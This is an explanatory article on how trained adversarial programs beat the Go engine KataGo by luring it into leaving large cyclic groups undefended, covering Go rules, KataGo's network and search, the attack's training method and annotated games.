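# Why superhuman Go engines misjudge cyclic groups, and what this shows about learned concepts

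## How Go groups live or die, and how KataGo judges them

KataGo is an open-source program that plays Go better than any human professional. But when its stones form a large closed loop around some of the opponent's stones, it can leave the loop undefended until the opponent captures all of it, even in positions where a beginner would notice the danger and defend. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program that exploits this weakness and beats the strongest KataGo network of 2022 in more than 97% of games, though the same program loses to amateurs. The puzzle is why a network that handles far harder positions gets these wrong.

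### Chains, liberties and eyes

In Go, Black and White take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, normally 19 by 19. Stones never move, and they leave the board only when the opponent captures them. The game ends when both players pass, and each player scores one point for every intersection they occupy or surround. White usually gets 7.5 extra points, called *komi*, for moving second.

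Stones of one colour that touch along the lines of the board form a *chain*. Diagonal contact does not count. An empty point directly next to a chain is a *liberty*, and all the stones in the chain share their liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, they capture the whole chain and remove it from the board. A chain with one liberty left is in *atari*, meaning the opponent threatens to capture it on the next move.

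Counting liberties is easy, with one trap. Here is a black chain of three stones (X) on part of a board, with the neighbouring empty points lettered:

```
.  .  .  .  .
.  .  a  .  .
.  b  X  c  .
.  d  X  X  e
.  .  f  g  .
```

The chain has seven liberties. Its three stones individually touch three, two and three empty points, which adds up to eight, but point c touches two of the stones and counts only once because White needs only one move to fill it. A computer program can avoid counting a point twice by starting from one stone, collecting every stone of the same colour that it can reach along the lines, and listing each empty neighbour only the first time it comes up.

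A surrounded group almost always needs eyes to survive, because the opponent can otherwise fill its liberties one by one. An *eye* is an empty space that a group encloses. Suppose Black has one eye, a single point, and White has filled every liberty outside. White can then play inside the eye. The white stone has no liberties, but it fills Black's last one, and the rules remove the opponent's stones first, so White captures Black's chain. If Black has a second eye, the same move fails, because Black still has a liberty there and the white stone has none. Most rule sets forbid such a move, and the others remove the white stone. White would have to fill both eyes in one turn to capture the chain, so a group with two separate eyes is permanently safe, and players call it alive.

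A "group", a looser term than "chain", is one or more chains that live or die together, usually because the opponent cannot cut them apart. A group is dead if its owner cannot save it against good play, even if its stones stay on the board for many more moves.

Many groups meet the opponent before either side has two eyes. If a black group and a white group have surrounded each other, they are in a *capturing race*, and the one that runs out of liberties first is captured. In the simplest case, neither group has an eye and they share no liberties. If Black has five liberties, White has four, and it is White's turn, Black still captures first, because White needs five moves and Black needs only four. But if Black misreads the five liberties as eight and plays one move in another corner, White captures first. Overestimating a group's liberties in a race does more harm than underestimating them,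 because an underestimate wastes a move on defense, while an overestimate leads the player to move elsewhere and perhaps miss the only chance to save the group.

In a race, strong players estimate a group's *fighting liberties*, the number of moves an opponent would realistically need to capture it. This number can exceed the literal liberty count. For example, White may need a preparatory move before filling a certain liberty, because a stone placed there at once would be in atari. The rules of capture depend only on the literal count.

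In a *cyclic group* the stones form a large closed loop around other stones. The opponent's stones inside the loop are the *interior group*. A toy version, much smaller and more regular than anything in a real game, looks like this:

```
.  .  .  .  .  .  .
.  X  X  X  X  X  .
.  X  .  .  .  X  .
.  X  .  O  .  X  .
.  X  .  .  .  X  .
.  X  X  X  X  X  .
.  .  .  .  .  .  .
```

The ring of sixteen black stones has twenty-eight liberties, twenty outside and eight inside. White captures it like any other chain, by filling every liberty, but has to do so both inside and outside the ring. If the white group inside is large enough to live with two eyes of its own, Black can never remove it. The inside then usually has no room for black eyes, so the ring has to find its eyes somewhere else or break out. A beginner can follow all of this by counting. But if a program counted liberties by moving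 around the ring without recording where it started, it would keep adding liberties it had already counted. The leading explanation of KataGo's error is based on this idea.

### What KataGo computes exactly and what it estimates

KataGo combines ordinary code for the rules with a neural network. The code determines legal moves and removes captured stones, which requires counting liberties without error. The network is a large learned function that takes in a board position and outputs estimates. It estimates whether a group is alive using numerical weights rather than a rule, and training adjusted those weights until the estimates came out right on the positions in the training data.

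Some of the exact knowledge does pass from the first to the second. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, the paper in which KataGo's developer described the program, listed eighteen yes-or-no values that the network receives for each point of the board:

| Values per point | Content |
|---|---|
| 1 | The point is on the board |
| 2 | It holds a stone of the player to move, or of the opponent |
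| 3 | It holds a stone with exactly one, two or three liberties |
| 1 | The ko rule, which stops players from repeating a position, forbids a move here |
| 5 | One of the last five moves was here |
| 3 | It holds a stone that a ladder can capture, now or one or two turns ago |
| 1 | A move here catches the opponent in a ladder |
| 2 | It lies in an area that is "pass-alive" for one side or the other |

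A *ladder* is a capture forced by one atari after another. A *pass-alive* area is one that a classical algorithm has proved safe even if its owner always passes. Ten more numbers describe the game as a whole, such as the komi and which ko rule applies.

The liberty row matters here because it only flags chains with one, two or three liberties. A stone in a chain with four liberties gets the same three zeros as a stone in a chain with twenty-eight, so for the toy ring above, these inputs show only that it has at least four. The flags give the exact count once an attacker has reduced a chain to three liberties, but by then it may well be too late to save a large group. Before that, the network has to work out for itself which distant stones belong to the same chain, how many liberties a long chain has, which chains make up one group, whether an unfinished enclosure will become an eye, and who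 is ahead in a race. The pass-alive flag helps only with groups that are already certain to be safe, which excludes a group that is still under attack and hasn't made its eyes.

The network that does this arithmetic is *convolutional*. It keeps a list of numbers, called channels, for every point on the board and recomputes them in each layer. In a typical layer, the new numbers at a point depend only on the old numbers in the 3-by-3 square around it, and the same weights apply at every point. The final network of Wu's first training run began with one layer that used 5-by-5 squares, followed by twenty blocks of two 3-by-3 layers each, with 256 channels per point. Information could therefore travel up to 42 points in any direction, over twice the width of the board, so distance alone is not much of an obstacle. Following a chain is harder because the connection runs along the stones. If each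 layer passes information about the connection one stone further, a winding chain of thirty stones takes about thirty layers.

Wu added a shortcut called *global pooling* because some decisions in Go depend on distant parts of the board. Whether to fight a ko, a contest in which the players keep retaking a single stone, depends on the threats available in other corners. In two or three of the blocks, the network computes the average and maximum of each of some channels over the whole board and feeds the results back to every point. In a shortened training run without global pooling, the network needed about 1.6 times as much training to reach the same strength. But an average over 361 points doesn't record where things are. It can indicate that some weak group exists, but it is hard to see how it could indicate that nine particular liberties belong to a particular chain.

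After the last layer the network splits into several outputs, or *heads*. The *policy head* gives each legal move a probability of being the right one, and the *value head* estimates the chance of winning. An *ownership* output predicts who will own each point at the end of the game, on a scale from 1 for the player to move down to −1 for the opponent. Wu included ownership to speed up learning. If the network loses a game because it misjudged one corner, the result alone doesn't show where the mistake was, but the ownership error does. The ownership map is also useful for studying cyclic groups because it shows directly whether the network predicts that a given group will survive. None of these outputs is a liberty count, so if the network represents one in its channels, it does so only because that improved its other predictions.

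### Search and self-play

KataGo seldom plays the policy head's first choice straight away. It searches. Starting from the current position, it builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time, and at each step down the tree it picks the move $c$ with the highest value of

$$V(c) + 1.1\,P(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_{c'} N(c')}}{1+N(c)}$$

Here $V(c)$ is the average estimate over all the positions examined so far beyond that move, $P(c)$ is the move's probability from the policy head, and $N(c)$ is the number of times the search has tried the move. The first term favours moves with good average estimates, and the second favours moves that have a high policy probability but that the search has rarely tried. When the search reaches a new position, it runs the network to get estimates, adds the position to the tree and updates the averages for the moves that led there.

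The usual measure of search effort is the number of *visits*, the positions examined before each move. One visit means no search at all.

Search corrects many of the network's mistakes, because moves inside the tree follow the exact rules. If a line of play reaches a capture, the stones come off and the network evaluates the board without them. At the edge of the tree, however, search relies entirely on the network's estimate. If the value head rates a doomed loop as safe and the capture is still fifteen moves away, every position before the capture gets the same wrong estimate. The policy head can make this worse. Wu notes that when the value estimates are equal, visits divide roughly in proportion to the policy probabilities, so a saving move with a policy probability of one in a thousand would get about four of 4,096 visits.

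Both heads learn from *self-play*, in which copies of the current network play each other using search. KataGo began with random moves and saw no human games. Training pushes the policy head towards the search's distribution of visits and the value head towards the actual result of the game. The search is stronger than the network alone, so imitating it improves the network, which in turn makes the next round of search stronger. The method comes from AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned Go, chess and shogi. Wu's first run lasted 19 days on at most 28 graphics processors and produced 4.2 million games, which supplied about 241 million training positions.

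KataGo learns from an enormous number of games, but all of them are between copies of itself. During training, it adds some random noise to its move choices so that it tries moves it would otherwise ignore. Even so, a kind of position that takes dozens of cooperative moves to build will rarely come up if neither copy has a reason to head for it, so training hardly penalizes a wrong estimate there.

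### How strong KataGo is

KataGo was already superhuman in 2019, judging by its results against ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reconstruction of AlphaZero. ELF had won all twenty of its games against four professionals from the world's top thirty. KataGo beat ELF in 239 of 400 games with equal search, and in 246 and 254 games in two 400-game matches with equal thinking time.

The network that researchers attacked in 2022 was much stronger. It had forty blocks, and Wang and colleagues estimated that its training used over 15,000 GPU-days, against 513 for the version that beat ELF. They judged it far better than the best humans when it used 4,096 visits per move. They were less consistent about its strength without search. In one passage they call the bare policy network competitive with top professionals, and in another they compare it to a top-100 European player, which is a good deal weaker. Many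 of the experiments use little or no search, and a blunder the network makes without search is the mistake of a very strong player, but perhaps not a superhuman one.

Training has since continued as a distributed project on volunteers' computers. By August 2024 the networks had reached 28 blocks, with twice as many channels per point. The current release of the program, version 1.18.2, dates from 30 August 2026.

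The most recent public test against a human came in July 2026, when Shin Jinseo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in a three-game series in Seoul. Shin had a two-stone handicap, which means that Black starts with two stones on the board before White's first move. This is worth a lead of about 17 points, according to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a report in the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报. Shin also had five hours of thinking time per game, then 30 seconds a move, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and had to stop computing while Shin was thinking. *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (Efimenko, 2026), a course that reviews the games, explains that Shin received a handicap because humans can no longer compete with the top programs on even terms.

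Even with those advantages, Shin resigned the first game on 17 July after 245 moves, according to 이 (2026) in *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽*. Two days later Shin won the second game by 4.5 points, which 천 (2026), in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*, called the first win by a professional against KataGo in an official game. Shin won the deciding game on 21 July by 11.5 points in 221 moves, according to 천 (2026) in *신진서, 카타고에 최종국 완승…역전극으로 '인간 희망' 쐈다*.

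The handicap put Shin about 17 points ahead at the start of each game, and he finished his two wins 4.5 and 11.5 points ahead, so KataGo gained ground even in the games it lost. This is a rough measure, because a player who is leading will readily give up a few points for safety. Still, it fits with the results of earlier matches without a handicap, in which Lee Sedol lost 1–4 to a leading program in 2016 and Ke Jie lost 0–3 in 2017. Headlines such as PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* should mention the two-stone handicap.

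Judging by press accounts, Shin did not win by exploiting KataGo's weakness with cyclic groups. 서울신문's *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* (2026) credits a strategy of taking territory and avoiding fights. Capturing a cyclic group requires roughly the opposite, a long fight around a very large group of KataGo's stones.

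## How trained adversaries found the weakness

Go players have used KataGo to practise and analyse their games since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited its trouble with cyclic groups before their attack in 2022. The researchers trained a second program, the *adversary*, to beat one fixed version of KataGo, the *victim*, and discovered the weakness by studying how the adversary won.

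### Exploiting a fixed opponent

A Go program's strength usually means its average results against many opponents. Game theorists also measure a player's *exploitability*, which depends only on its results against the opponent best suited to beat it. Count a win as 1 and a loss as −1, let both sides play each colour equally often, and write $u(\pi',\pi)$ for the average result of an opponent $\pi'$ against a player $\pi$. The exploitability of $\pi$ is then

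$$E(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}\,u(\pi',\pi)$$

A perfect player has an exploitability of 0, because no opponent can do better than break even against it. A player that some opponent beats every time has an exploitability of 1. Nobody can compute exploitability exactly for Go, which has roughly $10^{170}$ positions, but any actual opponent's average result is a lower bound. If an opponent wins 75% of its games and loses the rest, its average result is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, so the exploitability is at least 0.5.

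In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Bard and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind developed a method for training a program against a fixed opponent. When an opponent's policy, its way of choosing moves, is fixed, the opponent is effectively part of the environment, like the layout of a maze. Ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, can then look for the best reply. Their program also searched ahead, using the opponent's own policy to choose the opponent's moves.

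They tried the method on a replica of AlphaZero, and their program won 90% of its Go games when the replica played without search and 65% when it used 800 visits. The second figure is hard to judge because the replica was proprietary and had never played a human. Wang and colleagues estimated its strength in several indirect ways, and their estimates ranged from about 300th in the world to slightly superhuman. That left open whether the same approach would work on a program clearly far better than people.

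### How the adversary learned

The attack on KataGo uses the same idea and builds on a 2020 study in which Gleave and others trained adversaries against simulated robots. It requires *gray-box* access, which means the attacker can give the victim's network any position and read its outputs as often as needed, but cannot see the weights or calculate how the outputs depend on them. The researchers chose this restriction, since KataGo's weights are public. It means the method would work on any program an attacker can run, including a commercial one. The victim must also stay the same throughout, so it cannot learn from its losses.

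The adversary started with random weights and played many games against the victim, a frozen copy of KataGo. Its network trained much as KataGo's had, but only on positions where it was the adversary's turn, because training on KataGo's turns as well would have taught it to imitate KataGo. Wang and colleagues call this procedure *victim-play*, in contrast to self-play.

The attack also required a change to the search. In self-play, a program can use its own policy head to predict its opponent's moves, since the opponent is a copy of itself. Against KataGo, the victim, the adversary's own policy head would predict the wrong moves. In *adversarial tree search*, the adversary still chooses its own moves inside the tree with KataGo's usual formula, but on the victim's turns it runs the victim's network and samples a move from that network's policy probabilities.

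This changes which moves look good. If a trap has one simple refutation, an ordinary search would probably find it and abandon the trap. But if KataGo's policy head gives that refutation a probability of one in a thousand, the adversarial search will hardly ever try it, and will keep rating the trap highly. The search therefore favors moves that work against KataGo, whether or not they would work against other opponents.

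The prediction is exact only if the victim plays without search. A victim that examines thousands of positions will sometimes find a defence that its policy head rates as unlikely. Wang and colleagues also built a recursive version, which runs the victim's full search at each of its turns in the tree, but this multiplies the computation by the victim's number of visits. They trained with the non-recursive version and 600 visits per move. As a result, the adversary sometimes put off capturing a group because its search failed to predict that KataGo would save it.

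A new adversary that loses every game to KataGo learns very little about how to win, though it can still learn something because the network also predicts things like who will own each point. The main solution was a *curriculum*, a series of increasingly strong victims. The KataGo project publishes its old networks, so the adversary could start against an early, weak one and move on when it won more than half of its games. The adversary that found the cyclic weakness went through eleven networks this way, all playing without search. It then played only the 2022 network, which used more and more search, up to 131,072 visits per move. For most of this second stage, the adversary had to win 75% of its games to advance.

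### The pass attack

The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, not by using cyclic groups. It trained for 20.4 GPU-days, 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo, and won 1,047 of 1,048 games against the 2022 network playing without search. According to *Pass attack*, a page on the team's website, the adversary secures one corner, leaves the rest of the board to KataGo and places some weak stones there. KataGo could easily capture most of them, but it passes before doing so. The adversary then passes too, which ends the game.

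The outcome depends on the scoring. The team used a version of the Tromp-Taylor rules, a standard set for computer Go, under which an empty region counts for a player only if it touches no stones of the other colour. The rules remove stray enemy stones before the count only if they lie in a provably safe area. The adversary therefore scores its whole corner, while most of KataGo's empty space touches both colours and counts for nobody. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After its final move it predicted a win by 134.5 points on average, when it was one move away from losing by 86.

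KataGo's pass would be reasonable in a human game, where the players would agree that the stray stones were dead and remove them, but here it was a real mistake. Although some observers suspected that KataGo was following human custom, Wang and colleagues had switched off the options that make it do so, and its training used these rules more than any other set. The mistake involves the end of the game rather than whether a group can survive. A little more search also makes it much harder to exploit. Even with an exact model of KataGo's search, the pass adversary won 88% of games when KataGo used 8 visits but only 8% when it used 16.

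The team added a rule to KataGo's code to keep the next adversary from learning the same trick. The patched version may pass only when it has no legal moves left outside its own pass-alive territory. The pass adversary lost all 1,000 of its games against this version. The patch hardly affected normal play, since the patched network won 461 of 1,000 games against the original when both used 2,048 visits.

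The patch created a new weakness. In a *seki*, two groups share their last liberties so that whoever moves there first gets captured, and both players should leave the position alone. The patched KataGo sometimes has to move there because it can't pass. An adversary trained from an early KataGo network instead of random weights learned to set up these positions. It beat the patched KataGo but lost to the original. A later adversary that beat the patched version would therefore also have to beat the original to show that the patch hadn't caused the weakness.

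### The original cyclic adversary

The team repeated the attack on the patched KataGo, starting from random weights, and got the program that captures cyclic groups. It won at every level of search they tested:

| KataGo's visits per move | Version of the 2022 network | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | patched | 1,048 | 100% |
| 1 (no search) | original | 1,000 | 100% |
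| 4,096 | patched | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | original | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | original | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | original | 50 | 72% |

The adversary did at least as well against the original KataGo as against the patched one, so it isn't exploiting the patch. If the adversary played each colour equally often, its 97.3% win rate means KataGo's exploitability at 4,096 visits is at least 0.946 out of 1. The corresponding lower bound for the AlphaZero replica at 800 visits is 0.3.

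The win rate in the last row is less precise because it comes from only 50 games. The adversary won 36 of them, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. KataGo also ran 1,024 search threads in parallel in those games, which tends to weaken its play for a given number of visits. But KataGo used 10 million visits per move, which take more than an hour on good consumer hardware, while the adversary used only 600.

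The adversary's wins and losses were both by large margins. *Cyclic attack*, another page on the team's website, lists ten games against an engine using 4,096 visits. The adversary won eight of them by between 47.5 and 133.5 points and lost the other two by 155.5 and 231.5. It gives up most of the board to build the trap, so it has almost nothing if the capture fails.

Training the adversary took about 2,223 GPU-days, or 14% of KataGo's total. Much of this went into running the victim's search in the late stages of the curriculum. The adversary trained on about a million games, less than 2% of the number KataGo had played. An earlier version, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's computation, already won 94% of its games against the patched network at 4,096 visits. The adversary's network has only six blocks and 96 channels, and each evaluation takes about a fiftieth as much arithmetic as one by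 the 2022 network. With less training and a much smaller network than KataGo, the adversary is unlikely to be simply a better Go player.

### From short liberties to loops

The adversary did not use cyclic groups at first. At about ten stages of training, Wang and colleagues sampled five games against each of four victims, and a strong Go player on the team looked for patterns. This was one person's reading of a small sample, but the adversary's play changed markedly over training.

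Early on, the adversary often beat the weakest of the four victims, a small network from the beginning of KataGo's training, without any strategy the analyst could identify. The victims lost groups because they misjudged liberties in many kinds of position.

By around 220 million training steps, the adversary had a clear method that worked consistently against the 2022 network playing without search. It let KataGo build one very large group with few liberties and surrounded that group with kos and single stones in atari. KataGo didn't react to the shortage of liberties. Often its final mistake was to fill one of the group's last two liberties to connect it to another group, and the adversary then captured everything. Some of these groups were cyclic, but most were not.

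Meanwhile, the adversary began to lose more often to the small early network. The analyst didn't think this network had detected the trap. When it was far ahead, it tended to make safe but unnecessary captures, and with so many stones in atari, some of those captures happened to rescue the large group. Human beginners also survive by defending when they can't tell whether they need to.

From about 270 million steps, the adversary mostly relied on loops. It did very well against the stronger networks without search, but struggled against KataGo with 4,096 visits of search until nearly 500 million steps. The analyst attributes this to captures that came so soon after KataGo's fatal mistake that a modest search could foresee them. The successful attacks on a searching KataGo left at least three moves between the mistake and the capture, and towards the end of training the adversary learned to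 build loops that widened this gap. The final version had trained for 545 million steps.

The attack at 220 million steps is a reason for caution about theories that blame loops alone, because KataGo without search also misjudged large groups that had no loop. With a loop, the misjudgment seems to last for more moves, long enough to survive a search, and the curriculum rewarded attacks that worked despite search. The results by board size also fit this account. The adversary trained on boards from 7 by 7 to 19 by 19, but it beat KataGo with 8,192 visits only on boards of at least 12 by 12, the same sizes on which it formed a loop.

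### Beaten by a novice

The cyclic adversary, which beat KataGo at 10 million visits, is bad at Go. *Human games* records two games that it lost to Tony Wang, a novice player and the first author of the KataGo study, by 36.5 and 65.5 points. Wang also beat the pass adversary twice, by more than 250 points each time. When the team put the cyclic adversary on the online server KGS for a month, it played over 2,300 games and ranked around 17 kyu. Amateur ranks run from about 30 kyu for beginners up to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan upwards, so 17 kyu is the level of someone who has learned the basics.

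In the games against Wang, the adversary's search still used KataGo's network to predict its opponent's moves, although Wang plays very differently from KataGo. The team doubted that an accurate model of Wang would have helped much, since the adversary did poorly even against some other versions of KataGo.

These results form a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats the best humans, and a novice beats the adversary. Rating systems such as Elo don't allow for such circles. The world's top player had an Elo rating of 3,845 at the time, while Wang and colleagues estimated KataGo's at about 4,500 with just 512 visits. The adversary's 97.3% win rate against KataGo corresponds to a lead of roughly 620 points. That would give the adversary a rating above 5,100, and it should almost never lose to any human.

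The adversary loses to novices, so its wins against KataGo must come from something that KataGo gets wrong and a novice gets right. If it had beaten people too, it would have seemed to be simply a stronger player, and its wins would have told us little about KataGo in particular. Odd play alone doesn't explain the wins. The team also wrote simple programs that played at random, filled in the board from the edge, moved in a spiral or mirrored KataGo's moves. One of them won 45% of its games against the unpatched network when KataGo played Black without search, but none did well against the patched version. Beating KataGo while losing to novices doesn't identify the flaw, though, since the pass adversary did the same by a completely different route.

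The result surprised some researchers because self-play is supposed to remove weaknesses of this kind. If a program has an easily exploited flaw, playing against copies of itself should expose the flaw, and further training should remove it. Idealized versions of self-play do produce an unexploitable player. Czarnecki and others had also argued in 2020 that circles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, become rarer in games like Go as skill increases. The adversary still found such a circle involving KataGo, which was far beyond human level.

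### Is it only computer preparation?

One objection is that the contest was unfair. The adversary played a million games against opponents that couldn't adapt, and it could consult their networks before every move. Chess professionals also use computers to prepare for each other. Someone with a perfect simulation of the world champion to practise on could presumably find a way to win, but nobody would conclude that the champion didn't understand chess.

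Without further training, the adversary won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other strong programs. So a good part of its success against KataGo depended on preparation for KataGo specifically. The claim that it "beats a superhuman program" describes its results in that matchup, not its general ability.

Preparation explains how the team found the weakness, but not why the weakness existed or why it is so elementary. A prepared opening usually gives a small advantage that only another strong player can convert. This preparation produced an idea simple enough for a person to learn from game records. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, learned it that way and then won 14 of 15 games without computer help against the strongest program available on KGS, a version of KataGo. Pelrine also won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits,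 so the weakness carries over to another program much better than the adversary's particular moves do. A world champion might well lose to a surprise in the opening, but it is hard to imagine one repeatedly losing a huge group that a beginner would have defended.

The 2022 network was frozen, so it could not adapt to the adversary. KataGo's developer began adding cyclic positions to its training that December, and later networks learned to beat the original cyclic adversary. But in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained new adversaries that beat those networks too.

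## How a cyclic group is captured in a game

The adversary's wins tend to follow the same course. Kellin Pelrine, a 6-dan player, annotated one that Wang and colleagues consider typical. KataGo played Black, using the 2022 network with the patch against early passing and 1,600 visits per move. A slightly earlier version of the adversary, from 498 million training steps, played White with its usual 600 visits.

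### One game, move by move

White opens badly, and by move 9 KataGo, playing Black, has an estimated chance of winning of over 90%. Pelrine agrees that a strong human in Black's place would have a large advantage.

At move 20 White starts building a small group in one quarter of the board, as the adversary does in most of its games. By normal standards the group is dead. Pelrine calls it a "square four", which usually means a group whose only eye space is a two-by-two square, too small to make two eyes even if its owner moves first. White plays most of its other moves on the second and third lines, near the edge, and Black takes control of the centre. Pelrine suspects that this helps White later. KataGo can normally ignore a move or two safely where Black is already strong, so White can add stones there unanswered.

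A person would also call the small white group dead at this point, on the assumption that the black stones around it are safe. But the group still has liberties, so Black needs several moves to capture it. Suppose Black needs eight, and White needs seven to fill every liberty of the surrounding black stones. White then captures those stones first, even if Black starts, and the white group survives. A player in *Potential rank inflation on OGS*, a thread on the forum of an online Go server, wrote that the adversary gives KataGo dead groups that take up liberties from the inside, and that KataGo seems to treat these groups as certainly dead.

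At move 74 White begins using its "dead" stones to help encircle Black. Over the next hundred or so moves it slowly surrounds Black's stones in the top left, which join up into a loop around the inner group. A person looking at the board now would see a very large black group cut off from Black's other stones, with no obvious pair of eyes, and would start counting liberties. At this stage of such games, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%.

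Black's last chance comes at move 189. Several simple moves would save the loop and win the game by a huge margin. Pelrine thinks any human of KataGo's usual strength would find one trivially, and that someone who had played for only a few months might find one too. KataGo plays a different move, and after that nothing can save the group. (The commentary attributes move 189 to the adversary in one sentence, but Black plays the odd-numbered moves, and the next lines name the point where KataGo should have played instead.)

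The game goes on for another 109 moves, and KataGo loses by 83.5 points, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the team's page of annotated games. The patch against early passing keeps KataGo playing after the game is decided, so the 109 moves don't show how long the capture took. A human could not have made up the deficit either.

### KataGo's estimates before the capture

In most of the games it loses, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stays above 99% until very late. By the time the estimate collapses, often just one move before the adversary captures the loop, KataGo can no longer save it.

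Wang and colleagues also measured the error across many games in which KataGo used 4,096 visits. Their measure, the *cross-entropy*, is

$$L=-\ln q$$

where $q$ is the probability that KataGo gave to the actual result. An estimate of 50% costs 0.69 whoever wins. An estimate of 99% for a game that KataGo goes on to lose costs $-\ln 0.01$, or about 4.6, so the measure punishes confident mistakes heavily. In games that the adversary won, KataGo's average error was high for most of the game, and came down to about its level in ordinary self-play only 40 to 50 moves before the end. That is less foresight than it sounds, because play often continues long after the capture.

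The collapse isn't always a single step. In one randomly chosen game KataGo played White with 4,096 visits, and its estimate swung back and forth during a ko fight:

| KataGo's move | Its estimated chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 248 | 91% |
| 250 | below 1% |
| 254 | above 99% |
| 266 | below 1% |
| 268 | 99% |
| 272 | below 1% |

The adversary captured the group at move 273, and KataGo lost by 140.5 points at move 347. The ko may explain the swings. A player who wants to retake a ko must first make a threat elsewhere, and each threat and its answer delay the capture by two moves. If that pushes the capture beyond what the search can read, KataGo again relies on the network, which rates the loop as safe. Some of the swings could also reflect real changes in the group's status, since the adversary can let a trapped group escape and then trap it again.

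The adversary's estimates change much more slowly in these games and are less confident. It trained on games in which it often captured loops, so its value head had plenty of examples to learn from, while the 2022 network had very few.

### The games KataGo won

KataGo's wins are the natural place to look for signs that it sometimes detects the danger. Pelrine examined ten games won by the patched 2022 network with 1,600 visits. In every one, the adversary had built a loop or a loop with one stone missing.

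In four of the ten games, the adversary could have captured the loop immediately, or on its next turn with correct play, but let KataGo save it. Some of these delays happened because the adversary's model of KataGo leaves out the search that lets the real KataGo find the defence when the capture is only a move or two away. The adversary may also misjudge loops itself, or may just be bad at Go. These games therefore show some recognition of danger by KataGo, but only at the last moment and only because the adversary missed its chance.

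In the other six games the adversary never had a clear chance. KataGo broke out by capturing some of the surrounding stones or by connecting the loop to another group. This could mean that KataGo had detected the threat, but Pelrine points out that a player with a big lead would also make most of these moves to wrap up the game. KataGo could therefore have made them without detecting the threat. Its estimate just before each escape would help distinguish the two cases, since a sudden drop would mean that the search had found the capture.

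Even with a million visits per move, KataGo fell into a losing position in at least 46 of 50 games against the adversary. It lost 41 of them. It won the other nine, but Pelrine found that in five of those the adversary had trapped the loop and had a certain win before it blundered.

The adversary found the winning move in all five of those positions when its search included some of KataGo's own search. Simulating 10 visits for KataGo was enough in two of them, and the most difficult required 100,000.

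### Why search rarely saves the loop

*Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023), an introduction to the attack, compares the policy network to a player's intuition. If the loop seems safe by that intuition, defending it looks like a wasted turn, and filling its liberties probably looks pointless for the opponent. The search is therefore slow to explore these moves, even though they decide whether the group is captured.

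KataGo's value estimates don't help until the search reaches the capture in some line, and even then KataGo averages that line's result with all the others. If the search has examined 1,000 positions beyond a move and rates 999 of them at 99% and one, where the loop has been captured, at 1%, the average is still 98.9%. It falls much further only if the search keeps returning to the line with the capture.

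A user in the forum thread saw something like this when analysing a position from one of the adversary's games. After 10,000 visits, KataGo had spent at least 50 on every available move. This is one person's analysis of one position, but it is what you'd expect if KataGo rated nearly every move an easy win and none much better than the rest.

The number of sequences to check also rises steeply as a player reads further ahead. If each side had only three reasonable moves per turn, reading six moves ahead would mean checking 3⁶ = 729 sequences, and reading eight moves ahead would mean checking 6,561. Real searches check only some of these, but two extra moves can still make a trap several times harder to find.

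KataGo loses less often when it searches more, but not necessarily because it judges loops better. More search also makes the adversary's model of KataGo less accurate, makes KataGo's play differ more from what the adversary trained against, and might lead KataGo to form fewer loops. To avoid these problems, Wang and colleagues tested fixed positions. Pelrine took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits and found the last position in each where it could still have won. The team then gave KataGo more visits and checked whether its top choice was a winning move. They did the same with six positions in which the capture came only three moves after the mistake.

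| Visits | Correct in the ten positions | Correct in the six three-move traps |
|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 4 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 5 |

The zeros in the first row are expected, because KataGo had already misplayed these positions with 1,600 visits. The other rows show that more search helps. At 500,000 visits, KataGo still failed in two of the ten positions, playing a losing move in one and a move that postponed the decision in the other.

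The three-move traps are more striking because KataGo routinely reads much further ahead than three moves, yet it solved none of them with 5,000 visits. It still got the hardest one wrong with a million visits, but solved it with 2.5 million. With 200 legal moves per turn, there are eight million possible three-move sequences, so KataGo's search in this position was not so far from brute force. The policy head usually makes such a large search unnecessary by narrowing the choice to a few good moves, but here it seems to have favored the wrong ones.

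These sixteen positions all came from games against the earlier version of the adversary, whose training opponents had used at most 256 visits. Positions from the final version's games were harder. The team took five random games that the final version had won against KataGo with a million visits, and found the last position in each where KataGo could still have saved itself. Given a billion visits to find a saving move, KataGo chose a losing move in all five. The team estimates that a billion visits is about a hundred times what programs use in typical computer tournaments.

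The later traps are harder partly because the capture lies further away. Pelrine compared 25 wins by the earlier version against KataGo with low search to 25 wins by the final version against KataGo with 10 million visits. For each game, Pelrine counted the moves between KataGo's last chance and the fastest possible capture, plus any delaying moves KataGo had played. The average was 6.36 moves in the first set and 8.36 in the second, a difference that would arise by chance about 1.4% of the time. Six games in the first set had a gap of three moves, while no game in the second had a gap of less than five.

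Both the adversary and the amount of search changed between the two sets, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Selection could also explain part of the difference, because KataGo with 10 million visits survives the shallow traps and those games never enter the sample. The team thinks selection can't explain much, since the adversary still won about three quarters of its games at that level. Pelrine also found the later positions more complex, with more moves to consider.

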